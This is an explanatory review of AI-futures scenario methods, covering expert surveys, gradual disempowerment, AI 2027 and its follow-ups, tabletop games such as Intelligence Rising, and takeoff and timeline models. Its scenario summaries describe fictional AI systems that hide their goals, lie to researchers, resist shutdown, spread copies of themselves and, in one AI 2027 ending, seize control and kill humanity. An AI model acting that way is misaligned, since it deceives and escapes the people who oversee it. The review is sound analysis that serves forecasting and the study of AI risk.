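| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% |
| False information | 12.8% |

These figures are high partly because a financial loss of $100 billion counts as catastrophic. The participants also chose to answer a survey about AI risks and rated only the risks they knew well, so they may worry more than other experts.

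Saeri and colleagues also point out a problem for choosing scenarios, which is that people may find it easier to picture a security disaster reaching the catastrophic level than a slow social change. One possible sign of this is that excessive reliance on AI ranked eighth when participants named the risks that concerned them most, but twentieth of 24 when they rated severity. The researchers suggest that the severity scale may not have captured everything that worried people.

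Experts' familiarity with AI safety also affects their answers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but know little about basic AI safety ideas. A low rating from such an expert may mean that the scenario is weak or that the expert has not seen the argument for it. Surveys are therefore more useful for finding which futures specialists disagree about than for ruling futures out.

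### Gradual loss of human influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the most developed case for a future in which people lose control without any AI system seizing it. They argue that most work on existential risk from AI has focused on deliberate misuse and abrupt takeovers. Their scenario requires no sudden jump in capability, and each AI system may do what its owner asks.

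The argument begins with the claim that institutions serve people because they depend on them. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and the customer has money because an employer needs the customer's work. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 percent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending about 70 percent. Governments likewise depend on people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. This dependence gives people influence even when they don't vote, strike or boycott.

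If AI becomes a better and cheaper substitute for most human work, companies that keep people in charge will lose business to those that do not. Less money will go to workers, so companies will have less reason to produce what workers want. Governments that get most of their revenue from AI companies will have less reason to listen to citizens, as already happens in some states that depend on oil income. Companies can also spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising to remove the remaining obstacles.

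Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to give people an income would make citizens dependent on the state just as the state stops depending on them. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but have less and less say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food. In the relative case, rapid economic growth could hide this loss of influence.

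Their argument doesn't establish that the loss is inevitable. Retired people in many democracies live largely on public pensions and still have considerable political power. The comparison is imperfect because retired people are a minority supported by workers, but it shows that voters can remain influential without contributing much labour. The disagreement is largely about whether elections and courts can continue to constrain governments that no longer need most citizens' work. Political scientists could study this now in countries that live on oil revenue.

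This future also shows how hard it is to measure neglect. A search for the term "gradual disempowerment" would have found very few works before 2025. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a slow erosion of human values as an existential risk in 2002. Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, the source of two scenarios in the 2021 survey, begins with a gradual failure in which people set AI systems goals they can measure and slowly lose the ability to pursue what they really want. In 2024, Atoosa Kasirzadeh wrote about smaller harms that weaken society until some event makes it collapse. In the invented example above, finding two overlooked studies of future B would have put A first.

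The literature has also grown since. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one version step by step: companies adopt capable AI widely, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer pay for basic needs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) describes gradual scenarios as a new class, lists four accounts and criticises two of them in detail. There is less work on solutions. Kulveit and colleagues wrote that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They suggested measuring things such as AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. A statistical office's attempt to collect these numbers would probably add more than another story about gradual disempowerment.

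### Several superhuman AIs

In *AI 2027*, one American company is well ahead of the others. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld, 2026) gives that company, OpenBrain, two American rivals only a month behind. OpenBrain's most capable system, Agent-4, secretly has goals of its own, and in Veld's version it also resists when people try to shut it down.

Agent-4 expects to be shut down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself and forms an alliance with China's leading AI system. After the US president orders the shutdown, Agent-4 spreads copies of itself online and persuades more than a dozen governments to use it. The world comes close to war. The two allied systems then make a deal with a third, Elara-3, which is loyal to the United States. Humanity survives but loses three quarters of the outer space it might have had, with half going to the Chinese system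 and a quarter to Agent-4. Elara-3 receives the remaining quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies.

Veld chose this future because several companies were close to the lead at the beginning of 2026. Veld doesn't describe it as neglected, but there was a gap to fill. In comments published with the scenario, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, admits that he hadn't carefully considered what might happen if two such AI systems cooperated. Other projects had included several competing developers, but a story can do that without covering what their AI systems might offer one another.

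The scenario is also a good example of choosing a future because it differs from others. Veld kept the 2027 date, although it was not the team's median forecast, because changing too many things at once would have made the results harder to interpret. Readers can therefore attribute most of the new events to closer competition and Agent-4's resistance. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since Veld also made alignment slightly easier and the US government somewhat more competent.

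Late in the story, Veld had to decide whether the deal between the AI systems would hold. Both outcomes seemed plausible. Veld chose the one in which it holds, largely because it was easier to work out than the alternative, in which the world goes to war. That is understandable, but choosing futures because they are easier to write makes published scenarios less representative. Chaotic futures may be missing only because nobody knows how to describe them.

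### When one scenario becomes famous

Veld's scenario is also relevant to the worry that a famous scenario can draw attention away from others. Its middle events differ from those of *AI 2027*, but it ends much like one of that scenario's two endings, with a new AI system enforcing a treaty. Veld took this system from *AI 2027* after trying two other endings that did not work, and was unsure whether the similarity reflected a lack of imagination or something real about such situations.

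CFG also drew on *AI 2027*, using its projections of computing power as a benchmark for the largest possible training runs and consulting two of its writers, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Both also helped choose the events in Veld's scenario. If the three works agree on something, such as how fast training runs could grow, they do not count as three independent opinions.

This is evidence that a famous scenario shapes later ones, but not that people have stopped studying other futures. Familiarity can even help, as it did when Veld could explore a new question quickly because readers already knew the companies, the AI systems and the original endings. A planner can keep this advantage and still limit one story's influence by asking some contributors to write their scenarios before reading it.

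### Plateaus, other countries and good outcomes

The main scenario sets include a slowdown in AI progress: AI Disappoints in the British set of 2023, Slow Burn in the 2026 set, and Plateau in CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*. But these scenarios cover short periods. Plateau ends in 2029, and Slow Burn ends in 2030 with a few paragraphs on the following decade. A plateau lasting until 2050 would raise different questions, such as how to train new experts when AI does most junior work but still can't replace senior staff.

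The British officials give two reasons to take a slowdown seriously. A later breakthrough could surprise institutions that have grown used to slow progress, and China could overtake the United States. Whether a slowdown is plausible depends on how capable AI is when it begins. CFG assumed that AI agents would keep struggling with long tasks. But by February 2026, according to the Government Office for Science, leading models could complete about half of software tasks that take a person 12 hours. Slow Burn starts from a much higher level, with AI writing nearly all code by 2030. Older studies of AI stalling as a mediocre assistant therefore help little in planning for this newer version, and counting them as studies of it would make it look less neglected than it is.

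For countries outside the United States and China, the main question is often what to do about AI systems that other countries control. In Transformation Economy, most of the profits go overseas and Britain becomes more dependent on the United States. In Open Frontier, cheaper models make middle-sized powers less dependent on American companies but more dependent on Chinese ones. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) reports on a workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet.

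Canada, Britain and the European Union have people writing scenarios with their own decisions in mind. Countries without such teams have to use scenarios from elsewhere, in which they may have only minor roles. Veld's story includes Brazil, India and Pakistan in a list of countries that begin using Agent-4, but doesn't describe the debates inside their governments. Expert surveys have a similar bias. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, 79 percent of the participants came from Europe or North America. Even a future that American researchers have studied thoroughly may be neglected from the Brazilian government's point of view, because nobody has worked out what it would mean for Brazil.

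Good outcomes are neglected for a different reason. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had a compelling vision of how very capable AI could become part of society while people kept meaningful influence. British officials commissioned discussions of their 2023 scenarios with members of the public, who found the risks easy to imagine but the opportunities harder to grasp. Writers may have the same difficulty, in which case the scarcity of good futures in print would not mean they are unlikely.

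There are now more scenarios in which AI turns out fairly well. Augmented Growth, which British officials added in 2026, describes an economic boom. CFG's set includes an ending, Licensed Utopia, in which AI continues to advance under tight control after a major incident. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the non-profit group behind *AI 2027*, released *AI 2040: Plan A*, subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of". According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group proposes slowing research so that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, does not arrive until 2040 and the world has time to prepare.

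Such a plan is easier to criticise than a general vision because opponents can point to the step they think will fail. It also avoids the problem that led British officials to leave out favourable futures, because the AI Futures Project names the policy the plan depends on and invites readers to dispute it.

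## Writing a single future in detail and playing it out with people

A planner who has chosen a future still has to work out how the world could get there. One method is to start from the present and write down what happens over the next few months, then take those events as given and write the months after them. Daniel Kokotajlo used this method by himself in 2021 and with the rest of the AI Futures Project for *AI 2027*. For the hardest parts, the team also ran tabletop exercises, structured games in which people play governments, companies and AI systems as a situation unfolds.

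### *What 2026 looks like*

In *Vignettes workshop* (2021), Kokotajlo announced a two-day event where people would write plausible histories of the future, question implausible steps in one another's stories ("Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?"), revise their own and repeat. Some participants wrote dated events. Others, Kokotajlo recalls in Sun's interview *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025), wrote ordinary fiction about a day in someone's life in 2035.

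Kokotajlo's own story became a blog post, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021). It describes 2022, then describes 2023 assuming 2022 went that way, and so on up to 2026. In 2022, people enjoy talking to chatbots but don't find them very useful. Excitement is intense in 2023 and begins to fade in 2024, when the United States and China are fighting over chips. In 2025, AI matches human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, and companies use the same methods to build useful assistants in 2026. By then the internet has split into four territories, each with its own propaganda and censorship.

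Kokotajlo argued that most authors choose an ending and arrange the story to reach it, whereas real events run from past to future. Working forwards was hard. Kokotajlo often kept a step that seemed implausible because nothing better came to mind, and expected the world to diverge from the story quickly. But working this way also produced ideas, as when putting popular chatbots in the story made Kokotajlo consider how they would answer questions about their own feelings. Companies might train them to give a dull official answer, and users might then demand more personality.

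OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year later, and according to *Introducing AI 2027* (Alexander, 2025), the job limited what he could say in public. The promised sequel had to wait until he left in 2024.

### How the team wrote *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* (2025) one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again, and repeated this many times. They weren't aiming for a particular ending, and the first one they finished was a catastrophe. They added a second branch because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

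Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland worked alone for the first couple of months. By Kokotajlo's estimate, the whole project took five people more than half a year of full-time work. More than 100 people commented on a draft in December 2024, and the team spent the next few months revising it. During that time Scott Alexander, a popular blogger who had volunteered, rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging. Alexander takes no credit for the forecast itself.

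Real events sometimes made the drafts out of date. In an early version, California passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate advanced AI. In reality the bill failed, and the published version has no meaningful regulation. The team asked people who worked in Washington about the 2028 presidential election and then had JD Vance win, though Kokotajlo stresses that nobody knows who will.

While the team was writing, Kokotajlo's median date for AI to begin rapidly accelerating its own development moved from 2027 to 2028. They kept the story in 2027, partly because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year and partly, Alexander admits, because "it would be annoying to change". Changing a date in a detailed story takes more work than changing a number in a model and rerunning it, because the writer has to redo every event that depends on the date.

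In the AI Futures Project's *Summary*, OpenBrain, the leading American company, uses AI agents to speed up its own research, and in early 2027 they become good enough to automate coding. China, which is short of chips, steals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the US government gets more involved in the company. AI systems soon do most of the research, and people understand less and less about each new system. One of them, Agent-4, develops its own goals and lies about research that could expose them. Researchers find out, the news leaks, and a small group of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to return to a weaker system while China is only months behind. If they carry on, the AI wins the trust of the government and the armed forces, oversees the building of enough robots to manage without people, and kills everyone with a biological weapon. If they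 slow down, outside researchers help build a superintelligence that is loyal to the group. That superintelligence makes a deal with China's weaker AI, which also has its own goals. Most people become prosperous, but a few have gained power over the future of humanity.

### What a story can reveal that a grid cannot

Someone writing a story has to give each actor a reason for what it does, which can reveal motives the writer hadn't considered. Combining uncertainties in a grid doesn't require these reasons.

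Kokotajlo gives an example from an unpublished scenario written at OpenAI, in which one company pulled ahead. The companies a few months behind would then have a reason to demand safety rules and more openness, whatever they had said before. An official drafting such rules could expect new allies at that point and have a bill ready for them to support.

Dating events can also reveal conflicts in their timing. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence within 2027, but the next presidential election is in November 2028. American voters therefore have no chance to replace the president after they learn of the danger and before the decision about what to do. A grid that describes the world in 2030 would not show this problem, because both the election and the decision would already be in the past.

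As with *AI 2040*, critics can attack a particular step. One reader, Wei Dai, asked why Agent-4 does nothing in the slowdown branch when people lock the shared memory its copies use to coordinate, since it could probably have worked out that they had caught it. In a reply published by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo said the team had considered this and kept the scene. He said Agent-4 might be poor at company politics, might not hear of the decision in time, or might find an escape too risky. He also accepted that readers could treat the objection as a reason to doubt the slowdown ending. That ending, the more hopeful one, depends on an AI that is brilliant at research failing to protect itself at a critical moment.

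Writers can compare dated stories in the same way. Kokotajlo has run sessions in which people spent three hours writing a scenario and an hour reading everyone else's. They taped the printed stories to a wall, ordered by how quickly AI advances in each. Two people who seem to disagree about everything may find that their stories match for three years and then diverge at one event.

### The writer's assumptions and the scenarios written in reply

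Each step in a scenario depends on the ones before it, so an early assumption can determine the ending. *AI 2027* puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors. Max Harms thought the AI Futures Project had been too quick to assume a single leader, and he doubted that China would clearly fall behind. The project replied that most industries have a technological leader, and that once AI is rapidly improving itself, a lead of a few months becomes a large gap in ability.

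This is a reasonable defence, but it relies on another assumption, that AI will speed up research as much as the team expects. If the speedup is smaller, a lead of a few months stays small, and no single committee gets to decide for everyone. Veld's story of bargaining AI systems shows how much can follow from a smaller lead.

Kokotajlo mainly replies to such criticism that *AI 2027* is one branch of a tree, and that people can learn from a story this detailed even though it is very unlikely to come true exactly. In 2021, Kokotajlo also challenged anyone who later mocked the errors in *What 2026 looks like* to produce an equally detailed story that they had written that year. This would be a fair way to compare two forecasters, but a critic can identify a weak step without having written a better story.

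The team tried to get other possible futures written by offering $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. A few months after publication, Kokotajlo said about 15 people had entered a contest and most of the entries were poor. In one, life goes on as normal until a superintelligence suddenly breaks out of a data centre. In another, the Pope gives a speech and the world moves to global government. He particularly wanted detailed stories from optimists inside AI companies, who would have to explain how they would make AI safe and who would control it.

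One reader, Yitzi, wrote *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline* in reply. In that scenario, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests slow the growth of computing power, so AI doesn't start rapidly improving itself until the 2030s. The AI Futures Project agreed that this could happen, and gave an illustration in which each shock has a 30 percent chance. A writer who always chooses the more likely outcome would leave out all three shocks, even though at least one would probably occur.

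If the three shocks are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.7³, or about 34 percent. The chance that all three occur, as in Yitzi's story, is 0.3³, or about 3 percent. That leaves 63 percent for futures with one or two shocks, which neither story describes. Writing the most likely next event at every step therefore produces a future with too few interruptions. This is one reason the team's median dates were later than the dates in its story.

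### How Intelligence Rising works

A single writer has to imagine how every government and company would respond, whereas in a tabletop exercise different people make those decisions and can surprise one another. The best documented example for AI is Intelligence Rising, which researchers at Oxford and Cambridge developed from a free-form role play first tried in 2017. *Intelligence Rising*, a history of the game by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, lists five versions, including an educational board game and a role play for senior decision-makers.

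In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) describe the version they ran most often. The players form four teams, usually of two or three people. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents about two years and goes as follows.

1. The teams negotiate, and each chooses up to two policy actions. These can be anything the players think of, such as offering visas to researchers or blockading Taiwan.
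2. Teams that can do AI research divide their capacity between projects on a "technology tree", a chart showing which advances make others possible. They can also spend it on safety.
3. All the teams commit themselves before they know what the others have chosen, and they can keep some choices secret.
4. The facilitator works out the results, using dice and each team's scores for budget, military strength, cyber power and "soft power" (influence without force).

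If China's team secretly tries to steal Alphabet's research, the facilitator compares the two sides' cyber power, rolls a die and tells China's players the result in private. If the teams have signed a treaty to slow down, the facilitator asks each one in secret whether it will comply. Cheating is harder if the teams put more effort into verification.

The top level of the technology tree is transformative AI. Every team that builds it has to roll for safety, and the game ends badly if any of the systems is unsafe. If each system had an 80 percent chance of being safe (an invented figure), the chance of a good ending would be 80 percent with one developer and 0.8³, or about 51 percent, with three. The added risk matters because several teams often reach the top level on the last turn.

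### What happened in 43 games

Three facilitators ran the 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, for a total of almost 200 hours. Five took place at effective altruism conferences, with 20 to 60 players each. The other 38 had between 4 and 20 players, usually 8 to 12, from AI companies, think tanks, universities and other groups.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues found twelve recurring patterns in the games. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events, and a team that neglected security could lose its lead at the end. Companies urged governments to take safety seriously but put off their own safety work. When one side was about to build transformative AI, the runner-up often attacked. In about a third of the more recent games, China seized Taiwan's chip factories, which slowed but did not stop AI development in the West. Teams rarely agreed to slow down or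 to develop AI jointly, and when they did, at least one usually cheated.

The designers' rules contributed to several of these patterns.

| What the facilitators saw | A rule or design choice that encouraged it |
|---|---|
| Companies moved faster than governments could regulate them | The designers had companies race ahead unless governments acted early |
| Global stability fell from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn | New AI products caused problems that lowered stability until someone dealt with them |
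| China nationalised companies more easily than the United States did | American attempts had to pass extra checks representing Congress or the courts |
| Elections disrupted American plans | The facilitator rolled dice for a US election every two turns |

These rules may be realistic, but a game that includes them can't provide independent evidence that they are. The players' free choices are more informative. Players representing China's government and its technology company often sat together and acted as one team, although nobody had told them to. In almost every game, the facilitator gave the team about to release transformative AI an explicit chance to delay because of safety concerns. No team took it, even though many players already knew about the risks.

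That result is striking, but the players were trying to win a game that lasted an afternoon. A real chief executive would have months to hesitate, and staff, lawyers and a family to consider. Games in which teams paused before reaching the top level often ended better, but the facilitators thought this caution was perhaps less realistic.

How the results were collected also limits what they can show. The three facilitators had helped design the game, had compared notes over the years, and wrote the paper with one colleague. They had filled in records for only 17 of the 43 games, so they relied partly on memory, and they mostly report that something happened "often" or "in most games" without counting. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge nearly all of this, but point out that at least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

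But expertise in AI doesn't make someone good at playing a foreign government. Running the games made the facilitators more worried about a war over AI. They also became more willing to accept China winning the race if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries, partly because the players representing China tended to take safety seriously. However, 21 of the games took place in Britain, 7 in the United States, 8 online and none in China. The facilitators noticed that even Americans struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other. The way a mostly Western group plays China is therefore weak evidence of what the Chinese government would do.

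The choice of teams matters too. In early trials, the designers found that actors without advanced AI or direct power over it had little effect on the outcome, so they left those actors out. They now concede that the game underestimated small companies. It treated start-ups as outside shocks, when firms such as OpenAI were in fact producing many of the best systems.

### The AI Futures Project's exercise

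The AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes a narrower, four-hour game for 8 to 14 people. The game begins in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* story, when an American company has just built an AI that codes better than any person and China has stolen a copy. The team chose this date because it was the last point where the story still felt close to a robust prediction. After that, governments might consider extreme measures, and what happens depends much more on their choices.

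*AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an invitation from Ω Labs, a community space that hosted the game, lists the roles: the US government, the leading company's management and its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AI systems. Each turn lasts about 30 minutes and covers one to three months. A facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain.

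In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler recounts playing the AI. A dice roll decided its values, and Adler got an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. The AI became more capable every round, but Adler points out that a real superintelligence would have better plans than any player could think of. The last rounds, which decide whether humanity survives, are therefore probably the least reliable.

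The team had run the exercise more than 30 times when it wrote this description. Most games ended with superintelligence. All included cyberattacks, some included an invasion of Taiwan, and a few included a third world war. About 25 of these exercises informed *AI 2027*. When the writers reached the strangest parts of 2027, they stopped drafting, played several games and went back to the story. They considered writing up one of the games but borrowed ideas from them instead.

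Kokotajlo's favourite idea from the games, which the team hadn't thought of before, was a reliable lie detector. In one game, players asked their very capable AI systems to invent one. The American and Chinese governments could then agree to a treaty that neither would otherwise have trusted, because they could test each other's leaders every day by asking whether they knew of anyone breaking it. But the US president also used the device to test officials' loyalty and found that many were only pretending to be loyal, which led to a coup and a countercoup.

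This is useful even if the players did not behave like real presidents. If AI could produce such a device, diplomats and constitutional lawyers would need to think about it in advance, whoever came up with the idea. The share of games that ended in war is much less useful, because it depends on who played, how the facilitator ruled and where the game began. Every group also started from the AI Futures Project's version of April 2027 and accepted its pace of progress, so even hundreds of games could not show whether that pace was right.

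Kokotajlo and colleagues call predicting the arrival of superhuman AI an "impossible task", but they think it is worth attempting, just as it is worthwhile for the US military to run games about a war over Taiwan. Gruetzemacher and colleagues want other teams to design their own games and run them in other parts of the world. If Chinese officials played their own government and still spent as much on safety as Western players did in that role, the facilitators' impression of China would be easier to believe.

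## Models of when advanced AI arrives and how fast it improves

The AI Futures Project's exercise uses models to set the pace of AI progress. In nearly all of them, as in the toy model of automated research, better AI speeds up further research. In these models, each improvement also takes more work than the last, because researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first. Progress accelerates only if the speedup from better AI outweighs this growing difficulty.

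### The research equation

Modellers usually describe both effects with an equation from the economics of growth:

growth rate of *S* = *c* × *R*^λ ÷ *S*^β

- *S* is the efficiency of AI software. If it doubles, developers need half as much computing power for the same result.
- *R* is the amount of research going on at one time, such as the number of equally good researchers.
- λ (lambda) is between 0 and 1 and allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the pace.
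- β (beta) measures how quickly discoveries get harder. If β is 0.5 and *R* stays the same, the growth rate halves each time *S* quadruples.
- *c* is a constant that sets the units of time.

If AI systems do all the research and the number of chips is fixed, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *S*. The growth rate is then proportional to *S*^(λ − β), and progress accelerates if λ is greater than β.

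If λ = 0.7 and β = 0.4, for example, each doubling of *S* takes about 19 percent less time than the one before. After a first doubling of 12 months, the next two take 9.7 and 7.9 months. With the two values swapped, they take 14.8 and 18.2 months, so software still improves, but more and more slowly.

Researchers also need chips to run experiments. If research depends equally on researchers and experimental computing power, and only the number of researchers grows, the condition becomes λ/2 > β. The first example no longer meets it, because 0.35 is less than 0.4. Two people who agree on how quickly discoveries get harder can therefore disagree about whether AI research would keep accelerating, because one thinks experiments limit progress more than the other does.

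### Davidson's compute-centric model

Most later work builds on Davidson's 2023 takeoff model. Its central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A company with ten times as many chips and software three times as efficient has 30 times the effective compute.

Davidson first estimated how much computation a developer would need to train AI that could do all the cognitive work in the economy. The central guess was 10^36 arithmetic operations, using the algorithms of 2020. Davidson then guessed that AI able to do a fifth of that work, measured by economic value, would need about 10,000 times less computation. The length of the takeoff is the time between reaching the lower requirement and reaching the higher one.

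If effective compute grew tenfold every year, crossing the gap would take four years. In the model, growth speeds up along the way because AI that can do a fifth of all cognitive work attracts more investment and helps design better chips and software. Davidson's central estimate was about three years.

The two guesses about training were the weak point. In 2023, nobody had a good way to measure how much of the gap AI had crossed, so nobody could refute a critic who preferred a million-to-one gap.

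### Task length and the *AI 2027* model

METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI systems, published a possible measure of AI progress in March 2025. Its researchers timed skilled people on software tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models and estimated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. They call this the model's 50 percent time horizon. It was about an hour for the best model at the time and had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

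The AI Futures Project used this trend to forecast when the "superhuman coder" in *AI 2027* would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task a company's best engineer can do, but faster and more cheaply. One method in the project's April 2025 model extended the trend until the time horizon was long enough for such an AI. A second method took into account that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. It estimated when AI would reach the top of a benchmark of AI research tasks, then added time for the remaining differences between the benchmark and real work, such as working in large codebases or without outside feedback. Both methods allowed for AI speeding up research in the meantime.

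The shape of the curve made a large difference. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, a horizon of one hour grows to a working month (about 167 hours) in 33 months. The AI Futures Project thought that growth might instead be superexponential, with each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the last. The same growth then takes 24 months. If the curve continues, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, because 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45, so the horizon becomes infinite by then even if it starts at one second instead of one hour.

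In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), the pseudonymous blogger titotal objected that this curve forces an early date almost regardless of the starting data, and that the choice of curve was poorly justified. The curve also fitted METR's earlier measurements poorly when titotal extended it into the past.

There is a reasonable argument that the length of tasks AI can complete will grow superexponentially. An AI that could complete tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. Going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks may also take fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. But this only suggests that the curve bends upwards at some point, not when or how sharply, and a few years of data can fit many different curves.

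Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for pointing out several mistakes and unclear explanations, and said they would fix most of them. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland had given superexponential growth a 45 percent chance even without AI's help in research. He argued that publishing the least bad model available lets others criticise it and build on it. He later conceded that the corrections might change their median date significantly.

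The exchange supports this argument for openness. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that titotal also shared code, so readers could check the critique as well as the model. But even the least bad model may be too weak to support a date. The AI Futures Project had already released an updated version of its model on 8 June, and titotal thought most of the objections still applied.

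### How the AI Futures Model works

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier work with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a single model of both timelines and takeoff. Its new first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model's calculation has six steps.

1. The forecaster enters projections of computing power and of the number of people doing research.
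2. The model multiplies training compute by software efficiency to get effective compute.
3. More effective compute lets AI do more of the coding, until it reaches the level of the automated coder. In the first version, the forecaster used METR's time horizons to estimate where that level is.
4. Coding work and experimental computing power together determine how many experiments the company can run. If chips are scarce, extra coders add little.
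5. The model multiplies the experiments by "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. AI's taste also improves with effective compute.
6. The resulting research raises software efficiency, which raises effective compute, and the cycle repeats.

The program runs this cycle many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, producing a range of dates for each milestone. The milestone after the automated coder is the superhuman AI researcher, which can replace a company's human researchers as well as its programmers.

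Research taste largely determines how fast AI improves once it can do all the coding. Better taste alone can make progress accelerate if *m*, the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, is greater than β. This is the earlier condition with better taste in place of more researchers. With Lifland's inputs, the condition had a 38 percent chance of being met.

With those inputs, the median run took five years to get from the automated coder to superintelligence. Lifland's own median for this step was two years, and Kokotajlo's was a year and a half. The forecasters overrode their model, so the published dates depend on their judgement as well as on the equations.

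The new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had, in large part because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. The forecasters later moved their dates earlier twice, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The table shows their median dates for the automated coder.

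| Forecaster | Before the April update | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Eli Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | – | – | January 2029 |

The August dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, and they have wide ranges. Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that the automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would arrive after October 2070. When a forecast has such a long tail of late dates, the most likely year can be well before the median.

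Some of the April change came from new measurements. METR had revised its tasks, newer AI models had continued the fast trend, and Kokotajlo had shortened the estimated doubling time of the horizon from 5.5 months to 4. But Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, after being impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Growing from one year to three takes 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling this judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

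The curve's shape still matters far more. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing the input for superexponential growth could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. It says that time horizons probably can't be defined well enough to settle that input, and recommends estimating directly how much AI speeds people up.

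### Coding speed-up and revenue as alternatives to task length

The AI Futures Project came to a similar view by August. Lifland and colleagues wrote that nobody knew which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added two other ways to estimate the effective compute an automated coder would need, one based on how much AI speeds up coding and the other on AI companies' revenue.

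Their favourite was coding speed-up. The simplest version assumes that the excess of the speed-up over 1 grows exponentially. If AI makes coders 1.5 times as fast, the excess is 0.5. The waiting time is then:

months to target = doubling time × log₂(target excess ÷ present excess)

In an invented example, AI makes coders 1.5 times as fast, and the excess over 1 doubles every six months. Reaching a five-fold speed-up takes three doublings, from 0.5 to 4, or 18 months. If the excess doubles every nine months instead, it takes 27 months.

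| Speed-up now | Doubling time of the excess | Target speed-up | Months to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6 months | 5 | 18 |
| 1.5 | 9 months | 5 | 27 |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 5 | 36 |
| 1.25 | 6 months | 5 | 24 |
| 1.5 | 6 months | 9 | 24 |

A twofold error in the doubling time changes the result most because it affects every doubling needed to reach the target. Halving the present excess or doubling the target excess adds only one doubling.

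Kokotajlo's central inputs were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target speed-up of 20. The speed-up minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. Using the full AI Futures Model's median target of 32 instead would add less than four months.

The present speed-up is a bigger problem than the table suggests, because estimates of it differ by much more than a factor of two. A METR study found that AI made developers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4 times. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, a starting speed-up of 4 gives a wait of 13 months, while 1.04 gives 44 months.

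Staff surveys are also the main evidence for the doubling time. Anthropic employees' answers rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues corrected this to around 3.5 months because one new model was unusually far above the company's trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for researchers who thought growth was slower. The estimated doubling time will be too short if employees exaggerate more as they become more enthusiastic, though exaggerating the excess by a constant factor would not affect it.

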